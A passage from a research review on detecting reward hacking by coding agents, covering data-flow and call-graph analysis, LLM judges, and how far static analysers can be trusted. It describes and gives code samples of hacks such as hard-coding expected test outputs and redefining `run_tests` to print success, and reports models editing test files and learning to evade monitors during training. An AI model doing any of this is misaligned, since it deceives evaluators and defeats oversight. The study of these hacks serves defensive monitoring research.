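6          result = (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
7      return result
```

| Version | Data-flow edges | Control dependences on an `if` |
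|---|---|---|
| Special-cased | 1→3 (`nums`), 2→5 and 4→5 (`result`) | 3→4 (true) |
| Honest | 1→2 (`nums`), 2→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 2→6 (`s`), 3→4 and 3→6 (`mid`), 4→7 and 6→7 (`result`) | 5→6 (true) |

In the special-cased version, the only data edge from the input ends at the comparison in line 3. The input therefore affects the result only through the control dependence 3→4, which determines whether the stored 4 replaces the stored 0. In the honest version, the list's values travel from line 1 to line 7 along data edges alone, for example 1→2→4→7.

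A tool can check for this by following only data edges backwards from the return statement. If it never reaches a parameter, the input can at most determine which stored answer the function returns.

But the check is easy to fool. An agent could put its answers in a dictionary and return `answers[tuple(nums)]`. This creates a data path from the input to the return value, even though the function only looks up a stored answer. Writing `return 4 + 0 * len(nums)` also creates a path, but the function still always returns 4.

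Legitimate functions can fail the check too. A function that tests whether a list is in order might return `False` when it finds a pair in the wrong order and `True` if it finds none. Both answers are constants, and the input only determines which one the function returns. The same is true of many functions that return a category or a yes-or-no answer.

### A legitimate base case has the same edges

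Agents often mix a general algorithm with hacks, as *EvilGenie* found. A mixed solution has a data path from input to output, so the tool has to examine each return statement separately. But then it also flags ordinary base cases. Suppose that the task defines the median of an empty list as 0, and compare two additions to the top of the honest function:

```python
# special case
if nums == [7, 1, 4]:
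    return 4

# base case
if nums == []:
    return 0
```

Both additions produce the same edges, because each compares the input with a constant and returns another constant. Only the text of the nodes differs. The base case is necessary, because the genuine implementation would crash on an empty list without it.

The constants distinguish the special case from the base case better. If the visible tests expect 4 for `[7, 1, 4]` and 5 for `[8, 2]`, both constants in the special case appear together in one test, while those in the base case appear in neither. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends a similar check. The check extracts the strings and numbers from the agent's diff and looks for them in the tests, and then a person reviews each match. The review is needed because a test for the empty list would make the base case match too. *TestJack* treats common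 constants such as 0 as usually harmless and exact expected outputs as suspicious.

The auditor can also change the recognised input slightly. For `[7, 1, 5]`, the honest function returns 5 and the fully special-cased one returns 0. This requires running the code, but it directly tests whether the function handles inputs other than the listed one.

Constants that match the test values can still mislead. In one *EvilGenie* problem, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. A solution computed the answer correctly, compared it with values from the tests, and printed the matching one as a stored string. GPT-5 classified this as reward hacking, but the human reviewers disagreed because the stored strings only affected the formatting. The graph could have helped here because it shows that the comparison receives a value computed from the input, whereas the comparison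 in the special-cased median receives the raw input.

Experience with simpler rules suggests that a pattern alone would cause many false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026) searched 2,499 runs of a small coding agent for suspicious commands, edits and claims of success. The rules flagged 546 runs, but after a language model reviewed them, only 31 (5.7%) counted as reward hacking. The false alarms included new regression tests and correctly written boundary conditions. The rules were deliberately broad and didn't use data flow, so a graph-based rule might be more precise, but it would still have to handle the same boundary conditions.

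### Which checking function runs?

Grader tampering means changing the tests, the checking function or the scoring code so that a wrong solution passes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment that allows a simple form of it. The prompt says that the environment will call `run_tests()` to evaluate the model's solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one.

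A simplified version for the median looks like this:

```python
   # supplied by the environment
1  def run_tests():
2      assert median([7, 1, 4]) == 4
3      assert median([8, 2]) == 5

   # written by the agent
4  def median(nums):
5      return 0
6  def run_tests():
7      print("All tests passed!")

   # supplied by the environment
8  run_tests()
```

In Python, `def` gives a name a value, much as an assignment does, so the rule for reaching definitions applies. Line 1 defines `run_tests`, but line 6 redefines it on every path from there to line 8. The data edge into the final call therefore starts at line 6, and the assertions in lines 2 and 3 never run. To recognise this as tampering, the tool also needs a record of who wrote each line, which an ordinary data-flow graph doesn't include.

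Wong and colleagues observed several kinds of replacement:

- a function that returns immediately;
- tests with wrong expected values that match the model's wrong solution;
- tests of only the simple examples in the problem statement;
- code that prints the results without checking them;
- a helper named like an assertion that does nothing when the values differ.

A graph of the new function could reveal the empty function and the harmless helper, because in both cases no failure depends on the comparison. It could not reveal a wrong expected value, because changing the number doesn't change the graph's edges. Checking which definition reaches the final call covers every item on the list, because each requires a replacement definition.

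The answer still doesn't prove that the model cheated. Wong and colleagues sort responses into five categories:

| Category | Replaces `run_tests`? | Passes its own tests? | Passes the real tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | yes | yes | no |
| Attempted reward hacking | yes | no | no |
| Correct, with attempted hacking | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct | no | – | yes |
| Incorrect | no | – | no |

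The first three rows have the same data edge into the final call. A model might even write a `run_tests` function in good faith, because the prompt mentions one without making clear who supplies it.

Agents can also tamper with the files that tests read. If the submitted program opens `test_cases.json` and writes to it, a data-flow graph can show agent-written values reaching that file. But if the agent changes the file in an editor, the change is not part of the submitted program and doesn't appear in its graph. A monitor that reads only the solution also misses this edit. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) used a GPT-4o judge that was given the problem and the final solution but not the agent's actions, and noted that this judge could not detect tampering with the test files.

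Comparing the test files before and after the agent's work detects changes without a graph, but it doesn't show why a file changed. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini deleted the test script several times, but always after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up. The reviewers called this misbehaviour but not reward hacking.

### What judges catch from text

*EvilGenie* compared several detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but 30% of each problem's test cases were hidden, up to a maximum of ten. Language-model judges received the problem statement and the final solution. People then reviewed every submission that at least one automated method had flagged.

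The table shows errors on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which contained 12 confirmed hacks. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
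| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 made no errors on the clear problems, but the reported hacking rates imply that only about four of the 12 hacks came from those problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The count also omits any hack that every detector missed, unless a spot check of unflagged solutions found it.

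Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge didn't receive the tests, so it couldn't see that a strange output matched a wrong expected answer. It may have taken the output for an honest mistake. Showing the judge the tests, or a list of constants that match them, might have helped more than a graph.

The hidden tests were less reliable than the judges. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three used heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Some hacks also failed the visible tests, so a detector that checks only solutions that pass them would miss those hacks.

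Contest solutions are short and self-contained, which makes them easier for a judge to assess. *EvilGenie* cites ImpossibleBench, another reward-hacking benchmark, which found that judges did substantially worse on repair tasks in real repositories than on contest problems.

The judges in Wong and colleagues' study did worse on the replaced test function, even though the code was short. They scored 1,577 responses, without reasoning first:

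| Judge | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% |

Two of the judges missed about a third of the hacks. As the study defines them, all of these hacks replace `run_tests`, so a rule that checks which definition of that function reaches the final call would flag them all. A text search for `def run_tests` would probably catch nearly all of them too.

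The comparison is unfair to the judges because their prompt described the evaluator without mentioning the loophole, while someone who writes a rule for `run_tests` already knows what to look for. A more general rule could check whether agent-written code supplies any function that the grader relies on. This would cover loopholes nobody has listed, but somebody would still have to mark which functions belong to the grader.

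*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 records of agents' work for each model it tested as a judge. When the models detected a hack, they usually pointed to specific code, such as a hard-coded pattern or an error handler that silently lets a failure pass. But they tended to describe implementations that did almost nothing as poor engineering rather than reward hacking, even with a more explicit prompt. A graph could help a judge find such code, but the judge would still have to decide whether to call it a hack.

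### Structural features against text

*hacktrace* comes closest to testing whether code structure reveals reward hacking better than text does, although it doesn't use control-flow or data-flow graphs. It released 173,561 labelled records of Qwen3-8B attempting programming-contest problems in up to three rounds. The model could change only the solution in one setting and could also edit the tests in the other.

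The main measure is AUC, calculated separately for each problem. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest attempt at the same problem, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
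| 15 features of the test edits, from syntax trees | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution, mainly constants | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B reading the text | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The first 15 features come from comparing the syntax trees of the original and final tests. They record, for example, how many test cases the agent removed and whether it changed the checking logic. They can't detect anything when the tests are read-only, because nothing in the test file changes.

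The seven solution features include the share of visible inputs and expected outputs that appear as constants in the solution, much like *TestJack*'s check. Another feature is whether the program reads its input. This is a crude data-flow check, since a program that never reads its input can't have a data path from input to output.

Qwen3-8B recognised special-casing at least as well as the features did, so a graph would have added little there. It was much worse at recognising test edits, although it received both versions of the test file and a question that mentioned such edits. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught only 6.2% of the hacks when tests were editable, compared with 93.4% for the 22 features.

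These results suggest that comparing two versions is hard for a small model and worth doing with a program, but they don't show that syntax trees are the best way to compare them. Recording only whether the test file changed gave an AUC of 0.920, and an ordinary text diff might have helped Qwen3-8B too. The feature-based detectors also learned from labelled examples, whereas Qwen3-8B had only a prompt. A current frontier model would probably do better than Qwen3-8B.

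The labels may also favour the syntax features, because the GPT-5.4 judge that assigned most of the labels saw a syntax-tree comparison of the tests. A human reviewer who couldn't see the judge's labels agreed with 97% of 305 final labels, including 93% of the 60 labelled as test tampering, so any such bias probably doesn't explain most of the gap. None of the detectors compared gave a language model both the text and the structural features.

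The prompts may have made special-casing unusually easy to spot. When the tests were read-only, the prompt told the model that a solution could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. After the researchers removed that permission, the share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%. By contrast, test editing stayed about as common without the instruction to succeed "by any means necessary", so being able to edit the tests was apparently enough to lead the model to do it.

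The best practical detector in *hacktrace* combines the 22 features with the coding model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while generating text. It had an AUC of 0.997 across both settings. A monitor for a commercial agent may not have access to these internal states.

### When the agent learns to avoid the monitor

Developers may also use a monitor's score as a penalty when training a model with reinforcement learning. The model can then learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up the hack. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, with ten runs for each set-up. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking, and most still did with penalties from a simple judge or a classifier of the model's internal states.

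Under the Qwen3 235B judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were weakly associated with more misses. Other judges often missed the same hacks. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

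A dependence graph has no edges for comments or explanations, so persuasive text wouldn't change it. But a fixed structural rule has predictable gaps, which may be just as easy to exploit. If a rule never flags dictionary lookups, for example, a model could learn to put its stored answers in a dictionary. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made errors at random, leaving no pattern for the model to learn, and found that one with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

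*hacktrace* provides some evidence that structural features remain more reliable than wording when used as a training penalty. With a classifier based on word frequencies as the penalty, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its hacks, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. With all 22 features as the penalty, the AUC was still 0.98 and cheating stayed at 1.2%. The seven solution features alone did worse, with 10.5% cheating after 120 steps. These were fairly short training runs with one small model, so a longer run or a stronger model might still find hacks that the features miss.

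### Labels that need no judge

In most of these comparisons, a person or another model decides what counts as a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting opportunities to cheat and recording when an agent takes one. They added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. It might contain a hidden solution, game code with an exploitable bug, or a file with the opponent's instructions. Reading the hidden solution counts as a hack, so no judge has to interpret the agent's intentions.

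Across 21 games, 12 models used at least one planted hack in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three games. The averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The type of opportunity mattered too:

| Planted opportunity | Average hack rate |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions to read | 17.5% |
| Hidden solution | 12.7% |
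| Opponent's instructions to edit | 3.8% |

These rates measure how often models cheat, not how well monitors detect cheating, and results from Wordle may not apply to writing software. But the hidden-solution test, much like the median function example, is about whether the agent worked out its answer or got it from somewhere else. A coding version could give researchers reliable labels for comparing monitors, but only for the hacks they thought to plant.

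### Where a graph might add something

| Hack | Detection from text | What structure could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers in a short solution | Usually good | Little, beyond a list of constants that match the tests |
| Stored answers spread over several files | Untested in these studies | A path from the stored values to the output |
| Replaced checking function | Four judges missed 13% to 33% | Which definition reaches the final call, and who wrote it |
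| Edited test file | Poor for Qwen3-8B | A comparison of the tests before and after |
| Code that behaves differently under test | Untested in these studies | Where the value in the deciding condition comes from |
| A heuristic that works for most tests | Sometimes unclear even to people | Little, because the output may depend on the input normally |

Data-flow graphs may be most useful for detecting code that behaves differently under test. *TestJack* lists programs that look for "test" in their own command line or inspect which function called them. In a short file, a judge can see this directly. In a large project, one file might read the command line, another might store the result under a harmless name, and a third might use it to choose an answer. A data-flow graph could link the three if the tool that builds it can follow the value between files.

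Some pipelines for detecting reward hacking already give a judge findings from simple tools. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether agents copied or downloaded a program that they should have rewritten from scratch. A text-pattern search first looks for signs such as the original copyright notice, and the judge then receives any matches along with the task's rules and a list of the submitted files. The matches include no information about control or data flow.

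Wong and colleagues' environment is open source, so researchers could use it to directly test something closer to a graph. They could add a sentence to the judge's prompt stating which definition of `run_tests` the final call reaches and who wrote it, then compare how many hacks the judge catches with and without that sentence at the same false-positive rate. They would also need a version in which a plain text search supplies the same fact, to tell whether the graph had helped or just the hint about where to look.

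## What does a static graph leave out?

In a short file, a tool can easily tell a judge which definition of `run_tests` the final call reaches. In real projects, static tools often can't work out where a call goes, and they rarely warn when they leave an edge out of the graph. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) compared Joern's graphs of two Python programs with actual runs. The graphs showed 147 functions as unreachable, but 132 of them ran. Even a complete graph would not show who is allowed to do what, or what the code was supposed to do.

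### Why no analyser is exact

Suppose that a tool could always tell whether a program will make a particular call, and consider these two lines:

```python
search(data)
report()
```

The program calls `report` only if `search` returns, so the tool could also tell, for any function put in place of `search`, whether that function ever returns. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all functions. In 1953, H. G. Rice generalised the result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* that the full set of calls an arbitrary program can make is also undecidable.

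A tool can still be exact on many programs, and it can answer "unknown" on the rest. But if it must always answer yes or no, it will sometimes be wrong, and its designers have to decide which kind of error they prefer. The following code, simplified from asciinema, a program that records and replays terminal sessions, shows the options:

```python
1  play.set_defaults(cmd=PlayCommand)
2  rec.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
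3  args = parser.parse_args()
4  command = args.cmd(args)
5  command.execute()
```

Line 4 creates a `PlayCommand` if the user types `play` and a `RecordCommand` if the user types `rec`. An exact call graph would link line 5 to the `execute` methods of those two classes. A tool that over-approximates might link line 5 to every method called `execute` in the project, including ones it can never call. A tool that under-approximates leaves out any call it can't resolve, so it may miss both real edges here.

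### Soundness and "soundiness"

An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program can do. A sound call graph has an edge for every call the program can make, though it may also have edges for calls that can't happen.

In practice, whole-program tools don't meet this standard. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program tool that didn't deliberately make unsound choices. They coined "soundy" for analyses that over-approximate most of a language but knowingly under-approximate a few difficult features. For example, JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, and a typical analyser treats the call as if it did nothing unless the analyser can determine the text in advance.

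The designers could handle `eval` soundly by assuming that it might do anything. But then almost every function could call every other, and the graph would be useless and too large to compute. Chakraborty and colleagues ran into this problem when they used WALA, an open-source analyser, on a to-do list application built with React. With the more inclusive of its two settings, WALA found nearly all the calls that occurred in their recorded run, but fewer than 5% of the edges in its graph matched one of those calls. Some of the other edges may be calls that could happen but didn't in that run, though probably not most of them.

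Livshits and colleagues considered unsound tools useful for finding bugs but objected to undisclosed gaps. They asked researchers to state which features an analysis ignores and to compare its results with real runs. Eleven years later, call-graph tools still rarely show where or why their analysis is incomplete, according to *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026). A missing edge can cause a false negative by hiding a dangerous operation, or a false positive by hiding the check that makes an operation safe.

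### Where edges go missing

Calls chosen at run time are the largest group of missing calls in several studies. The asciinema program, for example, stores the class to create as a value in one place and uses it in another. JavaScript programs often compute the name of the function they call, as in `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. Such computed names accounted for 70% of the calls that WALA's more inclusive setting missed in Chakraborty and colleagues' to-do applications. Java programs can look up a class by name, which is a form of reflection. OPAL, a Java analyser, handles this when the name appears directly in the call, but not when the program first stores the name in a variable.

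Some function calls don't look like calls. In Python, reading `recording.duration` may run a function that computes the duration, and a `with` block runs one function on entry and another on exit. A tool that looks only for names followed by parentheses will miss all three calls.

A program can also generate or load code while running. The analyser can't read this code beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet or comes from elsewhere. In the to-do applications, code the program built from strings caused another 10% of the missed calls.

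Aliasing means that two names refer to the same piece of memory. After `p = &limit` in C, the statement `*p = 20` changes `limit` without naming it. If the tool doesn't detect the alias, the data-flow graph has no edge from that statement to a later check that uses `limit`. Stoltman and colleagues warn that Joern's dependence graphs don't resolve all aliases. Containers cause similar gaps. In one Java program, WALA lost track of an object that was put into a map and later taken out, because the tool had no description of what a map does.

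When a project uses a framework, the programmer writes a function and the framework controls when it runs, so the project's own code contains no call to it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski give the example of a class in the Python package oauthenticator. A separate framework calls the class's methods when another part of the program reads a setting that has no value yet.

Finally, a program's behaviour may be split across several languages, configuration files and build files. A Java analyser can't analyse a library written in C, and a JavaScript analyser may lose track of a value that the program stores in the web page and reads back. A program's entry point may also be named outside its code, as in the Python tool fabric, which names it in its package metadata. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski looked for entry points only in the code, they reached just 1 of fabric's 81 functions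 in a call graph that other researchers had drawn by hand. In another project, the analysis missed the main script because its file name didn't end in `.py`.

### How complete are current call graphs?

Researchers measure a call graph's precision, the share of its edges that match real calls, and its recall, the share of real calls it contains. Nobody can compute the full set of real calls, so researchers compare the graph with one drawn by hand or with calls recorded while the program runs.

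| Tool and language | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG, Python | Hand-drawn graphs | over 98% | 69.9% |
| PyCG, Python | Recorded calls in 39 projects | – | 49% |
| NoCFG, Python | Recorded calls in 5 projects | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| CPyGraph, Python | Its developers' own benchmark | 91% to 95% | 100% |
| WALA, JavaScript, stricter setting | Recorded calls in 10 small applications | – | 37% |
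| WALA, JavaScript, more inclusive setting | The same 10 applications | below 5% on one | 76% |

The first row comes from *PyCG* (2021) and the second from *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of runnable Python projects. The 49% figure understates how well PyCG works for security purposes. Of the called functions missing from its graphs, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the string method that strips spaces. About 12% of the mismatches arose because the two tools named the same function differently. Without those two groups, PyCG would have found roughly three-quarters of the called functions.

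*NoCFG* (2021) attributes its missing calls to reflection, which the tool doesn't support. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports the newest figure, perfect recall, but this covers control and data dependences as well as calls, and it comes from a benchmark that the tool's developers made. On an independent set of 112 very small programs, CPyGraph only matched PyCG, and each missed at least one call in nine programs.

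Small test programs are a poor guide to why static analysers miss calls in real applications. Rafieian and colleagues traced the calls missed by three Java analysers to their causes. The causes found in a standard set of small test programs explained only 2.9% of the missed calls in real applications, where application code, libraries and frameworks interact in ways that small tests don't reproduce.

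Java analysers may miss fewer calls than Python and JavaScript ones, but their results also vary. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a median recall of 88% across 31 Java programs, and a study of Android apps in which static tools missed 61% of the methods that ran.

### A few missing edges can cut off most of a program

Recall can make a graph seem more complete than it is in practice, because a missing edge also cuts off everything reachable only through that edge. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured this effect in asciinema and Sublist3r, a program that queries search engines. They identified which functions Joern's graph connects to each program's entry points, then ran both programs and recorded which functions executed.

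| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Unreachable according to the graph | 123 | 24 |
| Of those, functions that ran | 113 | 19 |

In asciinema, adding four missing edges reconnected 50 of the 113 functions. Three of those edges belong to the choice of command shown above. The fourth is a call to a function that is a parameter's default value. Reconnecting all 113 took 50 edges, most of which reconnected only one function each.

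A separate scanner had flagged six possible security problems in the two programs. Five of them were in functions that looked unreachable in the graph, but all five functions ran. A reviewer who used the graph to decide what to skip would have skipped those five problems.

These proportions don't describe Python programs in general, since the researchers chose two programs in which Joern's graph and a hand-drawn one disagreed. They also followed only call edges. Including the graph's other references to functions would have reconnected 10 of asciinema's functions and none of Sublist3r's. The result also concerns calls between Python functions. RepBench used Joern for graphs within single C and C++ functions, where fewer of these problems arise.

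Drawing call graphs by hand didn't solve the problem either. PyCG's developers spent an average of ten hours per project drawing them. The same 66 functions were unreachable in their asciinema graph and in Joern's, but 57 of those functions ran. Part of the gap may come from how the developers defined a call, since they may not have counted property reads and `with` blocks.

### When there is no graph

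Sometimes a static analysis tool produces no usable graph. PyCG made graphs for only 39 of the 50 projects in *DyPyBench*. It ran for more than six hours on six of the others, needed more than 60 gigabytes of memory on three, and crashed on two. WALA's more inclusive setting ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes on a web shop with over 65,000 lines of code.

RepBench left out the functions that Joern couldn't process, and Stoltman and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ systematically from the ones they kept. Its more detailed dependence graphs cover only 19 functions because the tool that makes them has to build the whole project first, which failed or was impractical for most candidates.

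Updating Joern, the tool that builds the graph, can also change the graph. Between two releases, the number of distinct call edges fell from 406 to 310 for asciinema and from 516 to 295 for Sublist3r, although the list of unreachable functions stayed the same. An operator who sets a monitor's threshold with one release should check it again after an update.

### What no program graph contains

Suppose that a library charges 25 cents for each day a book is late, but the first three days are free. An agent writes this function:

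```python
1  def set_late_fee(form, db):
2      loan = int(form["loan"])
3      days = int(form["days_late"])
4      fee = days * 25
5      db.execute("UPDATE loans SET fee = ? WHERE id = ?", (fee, loan))
```

Taint analysis follows data from untrusted inputs to sensitive operations and flags data that arrives without a suitable check or conversion. Here the form is untrusted and the database command is sensitive. Lines 2 and 3 accept only whole numbers, and the question marks keep the values separate from the command, so nobody can inject their own command. The analysis correctly accepts the code.

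The fee is still wrong, because line 4 ignores the three free days. It should be `fee = max(0, days - 3) * 25`. The corrected function has the same six data-flow edges, so no improvement in the analyser would reveal the mistake. The rule about free days appears only in the task description.

The graph also doesn't show whether the flow is authorised. The edge from line 2 to line 5 means that whoever submits the form chooses which loan to change. This is fine if only librarians can open the form, but a serious flaw if borrowers can. If the project checks the user's role in code, a graph can show that the check comes before the update, but not that "librarian" is the right role to require. Somebody has to write that policy separately, as the infrastructure monitor's designers did with its fixed rules.

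### Marking what the tool couldn't resolve

The simplest defence is for the tool to report "unknown", rather than "reachable" or "not reachable", when its graph is too incomplete to support a conclusion, but detecting the gaps is difficult.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to infer missing call edges from the function in question. Their rule changed "not reachable" to "unknown" if, for example, the function's name suggested that Python calls it automatically, or if its file had unusually few call edges. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five wrong verdicts on security findings. The missing edges were often several calls earlier, in code that the rule didn't examine.

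A better place for a warning is the point where the analyser gives up. Rafieian and colleagues built a system called CGRizz that adds such warnings to existing Java tools:

1. It runs sample programs and collects the calls that the static graph missed.
2. A language-model agent reads the program and the analyser's source code and proposes a cause.
3. The system accepts the cause only if a detector finds the pattern in the running program, a small test program reproduces the missing call, and a new warning in the analyser's code goes off at the right place.

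The researchers checked all 151 causes that the agent had worked out this way and found every one correct. They estimate that the resulting warnings would cover 74% to 92% of the missing calls in new programs, depending on the analyser. In a direct test on eight such programs, the warnings covered 23 of 29 causes. They don't report how many warnings were unnecessary, because a call that never happened in a test run might still be possible.

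That number matters if unresolved calls trigger human review. If 5% of 100,000 changes contained one, reviewers would have to check 5,000 changes, about five times as many as a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag. In the extreme case, the "unknown" label carries no information. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski analysed a collection of packages as libraries, their rule relabelled all 5,322 unreachable functions as unknown. An operator could limit the load by reviewing only unresolved calls that a change introduces, and by prioritising those near sensitive operations.

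### Asking for code that tools can analyse

An operator can also reduce the number of unknowns by restricting which language features the code may use. People may resist such rules, but a coding agent can follow them easily. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent CGRizz's reports on 47 missing calls and told it to rewrite the code without changing what it does. It succeeded in 30 cases, according to tests written by a separate agent. In one program, replacing a reflective lookup with an ordinary object creation restored 31 edges. The other 17 cases needed either a better description of a library in the analyser or information from running the program.

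Some of these rewrites make the code harder to maintain. In one, the agent replaced an instruction to "use all message types" with a written list of the types. The analyser can follow the list, but a programmer who adds a new type later must remember to update it. The rule is easiest to justify for new code near permissions, network access or test machinery, where an unresolved call matters most. An agent that can't avoid such a call could be required to state its possible targets, so that a reviewer or a test can check them.

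### Adding evidence from a run

A function that runs is reachable, even if the static graph shows no path to it. Recorded calls can therefore fill in missing edges, including those that depend on configuration or a framework. But a call that doesn't occur in a run may still be possible. Asciinema's own integration script executed 86 of the 123 supposedly unreachable functions, and another 27 ran only when the researchers added scenarios such as error cases and uploads to a local test server.

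Recording every call can also be slow. The test suites in *DyPyBench* take 71 seconds on average to run, but recording their calls took an average of 215 minutes per project. Recording only which functions ran is usually much faster and is enough to correct a false "not reachable" result. For agent-written code, the runs should happen in a sandbox, and the operator should choose at least some of the inputs, because the agent's own tests may never run the part of the program a reviewer most needs to see.

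## Do models trust an analyser's report too much?

Many models trust a report too much when it is reassuring. In the main experiment, notes that wrongly listed a missing check as present cut one model's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy. But the researchers made up these false notes, and the effect varied considerably between models and samples. Nobody seems to have directly tested how models respond to a report with no findings, which a monitor would probably receive much more often than an explicit false assurance.

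An ordinary gap in the analysis can make unsafe code look safe. Suppose a program checks `i < len`, changes `i` through a pointer, and then reads `buf[i]`. A tool that doesn't detect the alias will still report that `i < len` holds at the read. A monitor that accepts the report will miss the flaw, even though the line that causes it is in the prompt.

### True and false notes about the same operation

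In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao compared the effects of true and false notes on 916 PrimeVul pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. They used eleven model configurations from four vendors, for a total of 16,572 audits. In each audit, the model read one function, reasoned step by step and answered "vulnerable" or "safe". Most of the results come from a study set of 187 pairs, or 374 functions, with six kinds of prompt:

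| Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Every true note from the analyser | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the fix affects | 189 |
| True concerns about other operations | 183 |
| A false assurance that the missing check exists | 83, all vulnerable |
| A false alarm that the added check is missing | 97, all patched |

The models never saw the fix. Liu and Gao used it only to decide which notes were relevant and to write the false ones. Applied to `read_at`, their method would give notes like these:

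| Version of `read_at` | True note about the read | False note about the read |
|---|---|---|
| Check missing | Concern: `i` has no upper bound | Assurance: line 3 checks `i < len` |
| Check present | Holds here: `i < len` | Alarm: `i` has no upper bound |

Line 3 only sets `value` to -1, so a model can refute the assurance by reading that line. A model can refute all the false notes in the study from the function's own code.

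Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones about the same operations in the same functions. Both notes draw attention to the same operation, so the presence of a note can't explain the difference. Comparing a false note with no note would have mixed the effect of a note's presence with the effect of its being false.

The true and false notes differ in direction as well as truth. If a check is missing, the true note is a concern and the false one is an assurance. Any experiment on a single version of a function has this limitation, because the code determines which claim is true.

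### True notes barely helped

Giving deepseek-chat every true note raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +7 points. The result for deepseek-flash, which had reasoning switched on, was almost identical.

True notes about the operations that the fix affects did slightly better, raising accuracy by 6 points for deepseek-chat and 4 for deepseek-flash, but neither gain was statistically significant. True notes about other operations made no difference. A real monitor can't get notes selected this way, because nobody knows yet where the fix will be, so the 2-point gain is more realistic.

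This is disappointing if you hoped an analyser's findings would make a monitor more accurate, but not very surprising. The analyser reads only the function already in the prompt, and deepseek-chat had made no errors about program structure in the earlier test on short programs. Liu and Gao think relevant notes help mainly by pointing to the right operation.

### False assurances did more damage than false alarms

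The table shows the share of functions that the first four configurations judged correctly. It includes only functions that had both true and false notes.

| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Patched, true notes | Patched, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
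| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. In two of the ten cases, the model gave no verdict rather than a wrong "safe". The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is slightly larger, but it rests on only 29 functions and isn't statistically significant.

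The 11-point drop is relative to detection with true notes rather than without notes. On roughly the same vulnerable functions, relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points, so a false assurance left detection perhaps 5 points lower than it would have been without notes.

Surprisingly, when the notes wrongly described a check as missing, accuracy on the patched functions rose by 12 points for deepseek-chat and 18 points for deepseek-flash. The models often looked for the check, found it and declared the function safe.

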